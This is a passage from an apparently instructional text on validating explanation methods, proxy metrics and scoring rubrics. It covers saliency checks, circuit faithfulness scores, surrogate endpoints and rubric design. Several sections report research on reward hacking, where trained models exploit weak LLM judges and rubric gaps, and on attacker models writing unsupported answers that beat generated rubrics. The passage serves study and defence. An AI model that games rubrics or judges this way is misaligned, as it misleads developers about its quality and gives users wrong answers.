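*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) switched to images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. The original photographs may have been part of the problem, since any method is likely to outline the only object in view. The 2018 failure therefore shows that Guided BackProp can ignore the model on some images, but not that it does so on every task. That is still enough reason for users not to rely on it to find a model's faults.

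### Whether a check could refute the explanation

A score can also fail to test an explanation because high scores are too easy to get. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an October 2026 critique by Šekrst and Geld, makes this objection to a method that Anthropic researchers introduced earlier that year.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation, the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one point, and writes a short English description of it. The reconstructor uses the description to produce a copy of the numbers, and the researchers train both parts to bring that copy close to the original. For three Claude models, the copies captured about 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

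Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in two parts: that the state becomes active at apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part, which identifies the state. The second part explains what the state does. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed numbers, so a false account could score as well as a true one.

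They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first identifies Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with the one for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed in that way. The experiment therefore meets the condition that Šekrst and Geld call independence, which requires that a check be able to refute the explanation.

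Their argument shows that reconstruction can reward a false claim, but not how often it does. The Anthropic researchers deleted single claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the trend was noisy and covered only claims about the text the model had read. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes reconstructions that depend on the wording of a false claim. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one autoencoder's reconstructor to choose between a true description and a false one. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the false description came from a different conversation. When the two descriptions differed in a single claim, it was right 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with chance. Denamganaï also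 had to take the autoencoder's own descriptions as the true ones. Still, the contrast shows how much the result of such a test depends on how easy the false descriptions are to reject.

The Anthropic researchers do not treat a good reconstruction as proof. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any hypothesis by other means, as they did in their case studies. Šekrst and Geld reply that such means are missing where they matter most, for instance when a model may have a hidden goal, because researchers know the goal only if they planted it. They somewhat overstate the difficulty, since they also propose a test that works on any model. Researchers edit a claim in the description, convert the edit into a change of activation, and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts. But even if it does, the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions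 or something else that would respond in the same way.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used concrete tasks for evaluation, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had silently made something up. Performance on every task improved early in the autoencoder's training, but longer training could make it worse on some.

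Developers can also have a system test the claims in its explanation before presenting them. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that play Crafter, a survival game. Suppose the system drafts the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. It then removes the iron from the scene and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system cuts or rewrites the claim. To score the final explanations, the researchers had a language model use each one to predict what the agent would do in altered scenes, then checked the predictions by running the agent. The predictions were right 46% of the time, compared with 17% for explanations from the same system without the check. Asking the system to reflect on its draft instead gave only 18%. Part of the gain may come from using altered scenes from the same game for both the check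 and the scoring.

### Checking outputs against one another

Software testers call the lack of an answer key the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the correct output. Tsong Yueh Chen proposed metamorphic testing in the late 1990s as a way around this problem (*Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, 2024). The tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs satisfy a relation that must hold between the correct outputs.

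*PSALM* (2025) illustrates this with a program that computes sines. Few people know the sine of 1.3, but for any x, the sine of x equals the sine of π − x. If the program returns 0.9636 for 1.3 and 0.9536 for π − 1.3, at least one answer is wrong, though the tester doesn't know which. If the answers match, both could still be wrong. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would pass.

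A failure proves something only if the relation really must hold. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) mentions a fault in Google's map navigation that researchers found by swapping the start and the destination. But one-way streets can make the journey back longer, so a tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a fault. (Order-swap tests of automated judges apply the same idea by checking whether a judge changes its verdict when two answers trade places.)

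Forecasts suit this kind of test because their outcomes are unknown at first and known later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55. These add up to 1.15 instead of 1, so we can tell that at least one is wrong before the outcome is known. If the forecaster traded at these prices, a bettor could sell them two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens and one for 55 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 whatever happens.

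Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar of tickets traded, which here is 0.15 / 2 = 0.075. They show that this figure is also the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent, measured by the largest change to any one forecast. Here, lowering both forecasts by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475. So whatever the true probability is, at least one of the two forecasts is off by at least 7.5 percentage points.

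Now suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.40 that it won't. No bettor can guarantee a profit, so the measure is zero. But if events of this kind happen only 5 times in 100, the first forecast is 55 points too high and the second is 55 points too low. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly consistent. Only scoring forecasts after the outcome can expose such errors.

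Consistency may still be a clue to accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models about the next day's stock returns and ranked the models by consistency and by accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, although the models differed about a hundredfold in guaranteed profit and only slightly in accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tried ten logical checks, including the one for an event and its negation, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Results on some checks had a correlation above 0.9 with later accuracy, while results on others had little correlation with it.

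Consistency becomes a much less useful clue to accuracy once someone optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks they had adjusted it for, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. A developer can, for example, pass the negation check every time without improving accuracy, by asking the model for one probability and subtracting it from 1 to get the other. Repairing a contradiction well requires knowing which number to change, and *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes using the evidence and reasoning that a language model gives with each forecast to decide.

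### When a faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers can test a score, like a method, on cases with known answers. Rival definitions of faithfulness can rank two explanations in opposite orders without either definition being wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) looked for more troubling cases, in which a faithfulness score rates one explanation above another that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

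The explanations in their study are circuits. A circuit is a set of components in a neural network, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular task. To score a circuit, researchers keep its signals and replace all the others with signals from a different prompt, average signals or zeros. The closer the circuit's output probabilities stay to those of the whole model, the higher its faithfulness score.

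Geng and colleagues compared this faithfulness score with a more direct measure, how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on 100 new prompts. On one task, they counted correct answers instead. In these tests, they always used replacement signals from other prompts. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit has an advantage, and called a pair misranked if the circuit that did better on the direct measure got the lower faithfulness score.

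The study used fourteen tasks. For four of them, earlier researchers had identified circuits in pretrained language models: picking the right name to finish a sentence, completing a range of years, completing the documentation of a Python function, and forming an acronym. The other ten come from InterpBench, a set of small models, each built to contain a specified circuit.

In one experiment, they made rival circuits by swapping components in and out of the known ones. With signals from other prompts, the score misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of rivals, depending on the task. In most of these pairs, the circuit the score preferred gave only slightly fewer matching answers. The median gap on the four pretrained tasks was one percentage point, which can mean as few as three answers in 300 test runs, so some of these reversals may be noise. But the gap was at least five points in 333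 of the 2,879 misranked pairs. With zeros, the median gap on the same four tasks was 14 points, and the score misranked 53% of pairs on the task with years, which is worse than chance. The largest average gap was 61 points, on one InterpBench task where the score wrongly preferred rivals to the built-in circuit.

Another experiment used circuits from four automatic discovery methods. With signals from other prompts, the score misranked 13% to 24% of pairs on the pretrained tasks, depending on the method, with an average loss of one or two points. A developer who picks the highest-scoring circuit will therefore sometimes discard a better one, though usually not a much better one.

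Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which make the circuit run under conditions that would never occur in the whole model. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's own signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking for 96 pairs, and the same restoration also worked on new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, the result shows that replaced signals can cause a misranking, but not how often they do. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit with better answers may not be the model's real mechanism, because a different mechanism could give the same answers.

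### From built cases to natural ones

A known-answer test is useful only if success on built cases makes success on natural ones more likely, which requires the two to be alike in whatever the method relies on. In Pando, the rule depends on at most four fields, and each has a name that appears in the text. A real loan model may weigh hundreds of small cues, some of which it only infers. The way a rule gets into a model may matter too. Zhong and colleagues added theirs in one short round of extra training, while a model normally learns its behaviors along with everything else. Šekrst and Geld raise a related worry about the simplified replacement models that some researchers study in place of a production model. They liken these to biologists' model organisms, and complain that researchers rely on the replacement being similar to the original but seldom test whether it is.

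Geng and colleagues' results allow a rough test, because they applied the same score to built and pretrained models. Among the circuits from discovery methods, these were the shares of misranked pairs:

| Replacement signals | Built models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

Testing the score only on built models would have led researchers to expect roughly half as many errors with the first two kinds of signal. The built and natural models also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits, so the gap may have other causes. The answer key for natural models is also less trustworthy. The circuits built into the InterpBench models gave the same answer as the whole model in at least 97% of cases, but the published circuit for Python documentation did so in only 34%.

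A method's failure on a case built with a known answer is better evidence about real cases than its success, provided the built case is easier in every way that matters. Zhong and colleagues make this argument about the methods that found nothing in Pando. The argument is good against methods that claim to work on any model, but weaker against methods designed for patterns that models learn in ordinary training.

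A method can also do well by exploiting the way the cases were built. Zhong and colleagues included a program that, without using the model's internals, searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. On models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%, because it was built on the assumption that the rule is a tree. A developer who improves a method on Pando for long enough may build in the same assumption without noticing.

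Testing on cases that the developer hasn't used gives some protection against overfitting. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours improving an interpretability system, using only car-buying models that gave no explanations. The best of its 78 versions beat RelP by 2.0 points on car buying, 1.4 on other decisions and 0.8 on models with false explanations, though most of these gains were within the margin of error. Some of the improvement seems to have carried over to the unfamiliar cases. But those cases also had ten named fields, a planted tree and the same underlying model, so testing on them couldn't show whether the system depended on any of these.

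Cases should also have answers that a well-informed guesser wouldn't expect. Kim and colleagues point out that on familiar datasets, a language model can often predict another model's decision regardless of the explanation, because it can work out the right answer itself. So they trained one of their Crafter agents to avoid attacking monsters, a habit that a guesser wouldn't predict from general knowledge of the game. The loan team could plant a rule that no lender would use, such as refusing applications that contain a double space. A method that names income and debt would then be describing lending in general rather than how this model decides.

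The team could also ask several outsiders to plant rules of different kinds and keep them secret until B's results are in. The developers then can't tune B to particular rules, at least until the outsiders have reported enough scores for the developers to work out what kinds of rules they favour. If the outsiders plant the rules in copies of the real loan model, the test cases also share its size, training and data. But people can only plant rules that they think of and know how to plant, and the real model may have learned something that nobody would think to try.

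## Choosing proxy measures and scoring rubrics

The loan team most wants to know whether method B helps officers catch the model's wrong decisions. A study that measures this takes weeks, and the team has forty versions of B to compare. A proxy measure that a computer calculates in seconds could save a lot of time. An obvious candidate is comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's refusal score after deleting the highlighted words.

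The team can find out in five steps whether comprehensiveness is a good enough stand-in:

1. State the target exactly. Here it is the share of 20 planted mistakes that an officer catches while reviewing 100 applications with B's explanations.
2. Say why the proxy should track the target. An officer can spot a bad reason only if the explanation shows it, and comprehensiveness is higher when the highlighted words are ones the model relied on.
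3. Test the link on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in choosing the proxy. If the team chose comprehensiveness because it correlated with officers' results on ten versions of B, it should check the correlation on ten others.
4. Change the proxy and see whether the target changes. The team can alter some explanations to raise their comprehensiveness, then assign officers at random to the original or the altered ones.
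5. Decide in advance when to abandon the proxy. The team might drop it if a higher-scoring version turns out to help officers less. It might also suspend it whenever the bank retrains the model, until someone has repeated steps 3 and 4.

Step 4 costs the most, and a strong correlation makes it look unnecessary. A medical trial from the 1980s shows why it isn't.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised mortality

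In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy for the outcome that matters. Surrogates such as blood pressure or tumour size make trials shorter and smaller, because researchers don't have to wait for patients to have strokes or die. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

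People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent extra heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether this saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. By March 1989, investigators had tried the drugs on 2,309 survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the hoped-for improvement in the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats.

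After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times the placebo group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of these deaths.

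Extra beats did correlate with sudden death, but the correlation came from comparing patients who had many extra beats with patients who had few, so it couldn't show what would happen when a drug removed them. Heart damage might cause both the extra beats and the deaths, in which case removing the beats wouldn't repair the damage. A drug can also do harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate what statisticians call the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse.

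### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice published a strict requirement for surrogates in the same year as the CAST report. For Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a surrogate deserves the name only if a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for any effect on the true outcome. To make this usable, he turned it into a condition on the data. Leaving out his notation for time, and writing T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the condition is:

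P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, or the condition would be easy to meet and useless. The extra beats in CAST can't have met this condition. If a patient's risk had depended only on the extra beats, and fewer of them meant less risk, the patients on the drugs would have died less often than those on placebo.

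A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to when comparing cholesterol drugs, which could prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) points out that statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and strokes, while combined hormone therapy for women after menopause lowers cholesterol but increases heart attacks and strokes. Similarly, comprehensiveness might be a fair proxy for comparing two methods that highlight words, but not for comparing either with a method that writes sentences.

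A higher correlation doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that bowel cancer always starts from an adenoma, a type of growth in the bowel. Of every 100 people on placebo, 40 develop adenomas, and a tenth of these become cancers, giving 4 cancers. Of every 100 people on a drug, only 30 develop adenomas, but a fifth of these become cancers, giving 6. The drug has improved the surrogate but caused two more cancers. This could happen if it prevents harmless adenomas and encourages dangerous ones. The 2003 article describes a real trial with a similar pattern, in which men taking finasteride had fewer prostate cancers than men on placebo but a larger share of high-grade ones. The article also argues that a surrogate can mislead even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome within each group. On a plot of outcome against surrogate, the patients in each group then lie on a straight line, but the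 two groups can have different lines, and Prentice's criterion requires the lines to be the same.

The criterion is hard to meet and harder to confirm. Prentice considered using "advanced breast cancer" as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The category would have to be broad enough that cancers outside it hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk of dying from the disease whether or not they had been screened. Confirming this requires a trial that also records deaths, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the condition is equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the outcomes are yes-or-no.

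Current guidance instead asks for two kinds of association. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* recommends showing that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. The extra heartbeats met the first requirement but would have failed the second. Testing the second requires many past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and few fields have enough of them. Researchers who study explanations can run this test more easily than doctors, since they can produce twenty versions of a method in a week and test each on a few officers.

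People don't always apply the standards they have. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined selected appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. Of 37 surrogate endpoints, only 6 came with a reported measure of association. Manyara and colleagues recommend that investigators tell participants when a trial relies on a surrogate, but they could not find a published report that did this well to use as an example.

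### Seven metrics for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. One example is "the model would have approved this loan if the applicant had owed £2,000 less". Researchers usually judge these explanations with automatic metrics, such as the number of features changed. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether seven such metrics track what people think of the explanations.

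The researchers used 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about whether a mushroom is poisonous (30), which weight category a person falls into (30) and whether a patient has heart disease (25). Each of 167 online participants rated 12 of them, answering five questions about whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were closely correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

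Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with the quality score (0.31). The trust score compares how close the altered case is to real cases of its new class and to those of other classes. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in size. Some correlations were much stronger within single datasets, but their signs differed between datasets. In the mushroom dataset, four metrics had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with several of the ratings. These included the number of features changed and diversity, which measures how unrelated those features were to one another. In the weight category dataset, diversity and two other metrics had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlation stood out.

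Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for weight. The direction of these preferences is less certain than they suggest, because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the preferences were the other way round. Either way, a developer who raised diversity because it pleased people on one dataset would have displeased them on the other.

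The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Random forests did best, averaging −0.47, while linear regression averaged −1.25. In the case they examined most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

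This is good evidence against assuming that any of these metrics can replace people's ratings, but weaker evidence that no useful link exists. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.5 or more, so it would often have missed a real correlation of 0.3. Studies of people need such a power calculation before they start. The failure of combined metrics to predict ratings is even less conclusive, because each model was fitted to only 20 to 24 explanations. With so few, adding predictors often makes predictions worse even when the predictors are informative. The ratings also measure whether explanations satisfy people who don't know the subject. A metric that fails to predict this might still predict whether a loan officer catches mistakes.

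### What selection does to a proxy

The R² of 0.33 was the highest of 127 combinations, which is a reason to expect a lower R² from that combination on new data. Whenever someone uses an imperfect proxy to pick a winner, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality.

Suppose the loan team has 100 versions of B and picks the one with the highest comprehensiveness. Suppose also that comprehensiveness and usefulness, measured in standard deviations from their averages, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. Usefulness then equals 0.7 × comprehensiveness + e, where e averages zero and is independent of comprehensiveness. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by comprehensiveness doesn't raise the average of e, so the winner's usefulness averages 0.7 × 2.51 = 1.76. Choosing by usefulness directly would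 have given an average of 2.51.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average on the proxy | Winner's average on the target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

The gap between the proxy and the target grows as the team searches harder, but the target keeps rising too. Selection makes the proxy overstate the gain without making the choice a bad one. The team can correct for the overstatement by multiplying the winner's score by the correlation, or by testing the winner on officers before reporting how good it is.

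All of this assumes that the proxy's errors are normally distributed. Suppose instead that a bug gives each version a 1% chance of scoring ten standard deviations above the mean. Among 100 versions, there is a 63% chance that the bug affects at least one, in which case the winner is no better on average than a version picked at random. Even when nobody cheats, a long search finds the largest errors as readily as the best versions.

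Deliberate exploitation is different because someone, or some training process, produces candidates in order to score well. The correlation of 0.7 came from ordinary versions of B, but a developer who knows the formula can write a version that highlights half of the application. Deleting that many words will make the refusal score fall sharply, so comprehensiveness will be very high, but officers will learn nothing about the reason for the refusal. The proxy can then rise while the target falls. Goodhart's law usually means this, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

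The team can tell shrinkage from exploitation by measuring the target at several points during the search. If usefulness keeps growing about 0.7 times as fast as comprehensiveness, this is shrinkage and the team can carry on. If usefulness levels off or drops while comprehensiveness climbs, the old correlation no longer holds and multiplying by it won't help.

### Turning a judgement into a rubric

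Unlike comprehensiveness, many qualities have no convenient formula. A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of smaller ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a single overall score, separate scores for several dimensions, and yes-or-no criteria, where a judge decides whether something is true instead of how good it is. Weighted yes-or-no criteria have become a common way to score language models, usually with another language model as the judge.

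Suppose the loan team writes four criteria for the explanation that a refused applicant receives, and two explanations, X and Y, get these answers:

| Criterion | Weight | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the figure that counted most towards the refusal | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| States a value of that figure that would have led to approval | 3 | No | Yes |
| Tells the applicant how to correct a wrong figure | 2 | Yes | Yes |
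| Gives a reason that the model did not use | −4 | No | Yes |

In a common formula, an explanation earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and of each undesirable one it avoids. The total is then divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. Writing w for a criterion's weight and g for the judge's answer (1 for yes and 0 for no), the score is:

(sum of w × g over the positive weights + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over the negative weights) / sum of all |w|

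X scores (5 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 0.79, and Y scores (5 + 3 + 2 + 0) / 14 = 0.71. Anyone with the rubric and the judge's answers can check both scores, and an applicant can see that Y lost marks for giving a false reason. This is an advantage over having a judge give only an overall score, such as seven out of ten.

But the ranking depends on choices that the arithmetic can't justify. If the team had set the penalty for a false reason at 2 instead of 4, X would score 9/12 = 0.75 and Y would score 10/12 = 0.83, so Y would win even though the judge's answers were the same. Adding another criterion worth 3 that Y meets and X doesn't would also put Y ahead. Because the formula is a sum, enough good features can make up for a false reason, and someone who thinks that no explanation with a false reason should pass would need a different formula. With the original penalty, a blank page scores 4/14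 = 0.29 because it gives no false reasons.

Some of the rubric's criteria are also much harder to apply than they look. For example, deciding whether the model used a given reason requires tests on the model, because this is a question of faithfulness.

### Training a model to satisfy a rubric

A developer can also use a rubric's score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score far more strongly than choosing among a hundred finished answers does. A model hacks the reward when it learns to raise the score without doing what the developer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can happen. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important even though the judge is right about every criterion.

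The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and science questions that each came with its own rubric. In some runs, the judge grading the answers was GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. In others, it was GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel was not used in training. At regular checkpoints, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the judge had just started giving credit for were rejected by all three panel models.

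With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Its scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something that the criterion required it to state, or only touched on the right subject.

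A better judge therefore helps, but it is expensive and does not fix gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

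The reason may lie in what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided undesirable content. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer could mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more wrong ones. As the researchers say, the evidence for this explanation is correlational, because they didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away. They also trained each configuration only once. No people compared the whole answers, so the judgment that the trained model got worse also comes from language models.

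Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that requires no panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods are, the more of the rubric the model has absorbed. Within each run, the signal correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weaker judge it stopped improving at about the same time as that score. A developer can therefore use it to decide when to stop training. But with the stronger judge, the signal improved until the end of training, while the panel without rubrics judged that the model had got worse, so the signal can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

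### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

Writing a rubric for every question takes experts a lot of time, so developers increasingly ask language models to write them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such model-written rubrics on questions that nobody can honestly answer from the evidence provided. One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials of prevention and only very uncertain results for hospital patients, so the honest answer is that no such probability can be estimated.

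A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials of the drug. Another model, told to get the highest score it could, answered 0.0% and received 100 out of 100, while the honest answer received 36. The judge had followed the rubric, which treated a lack of evidence as evidence that the drug doesn't work.

Qin and colleagues ran this test with eleven models as rubric writers. For each question, an attacking model read the rubric and wrote an answer to beat it, and a judge scored that answer and a fixed honest one. Another model, the oracle, checked the attacker's answer against a certificate listing which claims the evidence allows. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacker's answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. Across all 150 questions given to every model, the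 attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics by the best writer, Claude Opus 5, and 26% of those by the worst, GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 5 was also the attacker and the oracle, so its own result deserves some caution.

The rates were 36% to 98% on 45 questions that the researchers selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on these questions, which shows that a safe rubric is possible. But whoever writes from a certificate already knows where the trap is, and a certificate is close to an answer key.

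An obvious defence is to tell the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence. The researchers tried this with three models on the 45 difficult questions. The rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether the instruction also led to rubrics that reward refusing to answer answerable questions.

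The absolute rates depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks for violations. Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle and kept the same 45 rubrics, attackers' answers and judge's scores. The share of rubrics counted as exploited was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini and GPT also flagged all 15 of the attacks that Opus flagged, but all three models worked from the same certificates, so their agreement doesn't prove that they were right. An audit also found that some of the fixed honest answers didn't fully meet their certificates. The figures of 8% and 26% are best read as a comparison between rubric writers under one checking procedure, not an estimate of how often generated rubrics fail.

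### Good rubrics, bad rubrics and no rubric

A poor rubric can be worse than none, even when nobody tries to exploit it. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) gave two small judge models difficult pairs of answers, in which the answer known to be worse had the more attractive style. GPT-5 graded rubrics for these pairs, and the researchers kept 300 pairs with at least one good and one poor rubric. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

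| Rubric given to the judge | Judge based on Tulu3-8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Rubrics did affect the judges. Good and poor ones moved the results by 8 to 14 points in opposite directions, so a random rubric made little difference on average. The experiment somewhat exaggerates what a developer could gain, however, because GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the better answer from the worse one. Nobody can grade a rubric this way for a new pair without already knowing which answer is better.

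Kawabata and Sugawara train a judge to reject bad rubrics. They had a model write 16 rubrics for each pair in a training set and recorded which ones moved its verdict towards the known preference and which moved it away. With these examples, they trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before judging. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it judges the pair without one. Across four tests, this raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% for the Tulu judge and from 74.7% to 78.5% for the Qwen judge, compared with similarly trained judges that used no rubrics. Rubrics from a model four times as large did about as well for Qwen, but they raised the Tulu judge to 70.4%, so better rubrics helped Tulu much more than learning to reject bad ones. The training also relies on known preferences, and if those favour fluent but wrong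 answers, the judge will learn to accept rubrics that favour them too.

A rubric is a proxy, so the loan team can put it through the same five steps. Step 4 matters most if the team plans to train a model on the rubric's score. The team can train the model briefly, then show officers pairs of explanations from before and after training, without showing them the rubric or saying which is which. If the rubric's score has gone up but the officers prefer the old explanations, the team should stop training and check which criteria produced the gain. It should repeat the comparison as training continues, because a rubric that was safe to train on at first may not remain so.

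## Designing a human study

The loan team eventually has to run a study with the officers, because a formula or rubric can't show whether people find method B's explanations convincing or work better with them. The claims the study can support depend mostly on what the team asks the officers to do.

### Rating, predicting and using

The officers could rate B's explanations or choose between B's and A's. They could also read an explanation and predict the model's decision, or review applications with the explanations in front of them, as they would at work.

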